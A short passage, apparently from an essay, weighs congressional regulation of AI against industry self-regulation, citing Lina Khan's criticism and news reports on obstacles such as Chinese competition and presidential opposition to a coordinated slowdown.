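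Congress could set the limits itself, which would make a private agreement unnecessary. Former FTC chair Lina Khan wants Congress to help regulate AI and calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Even the subscribers suing the companies don't object to the companies asking for regulation. But an American law wouldn't slow Chinese developers, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.
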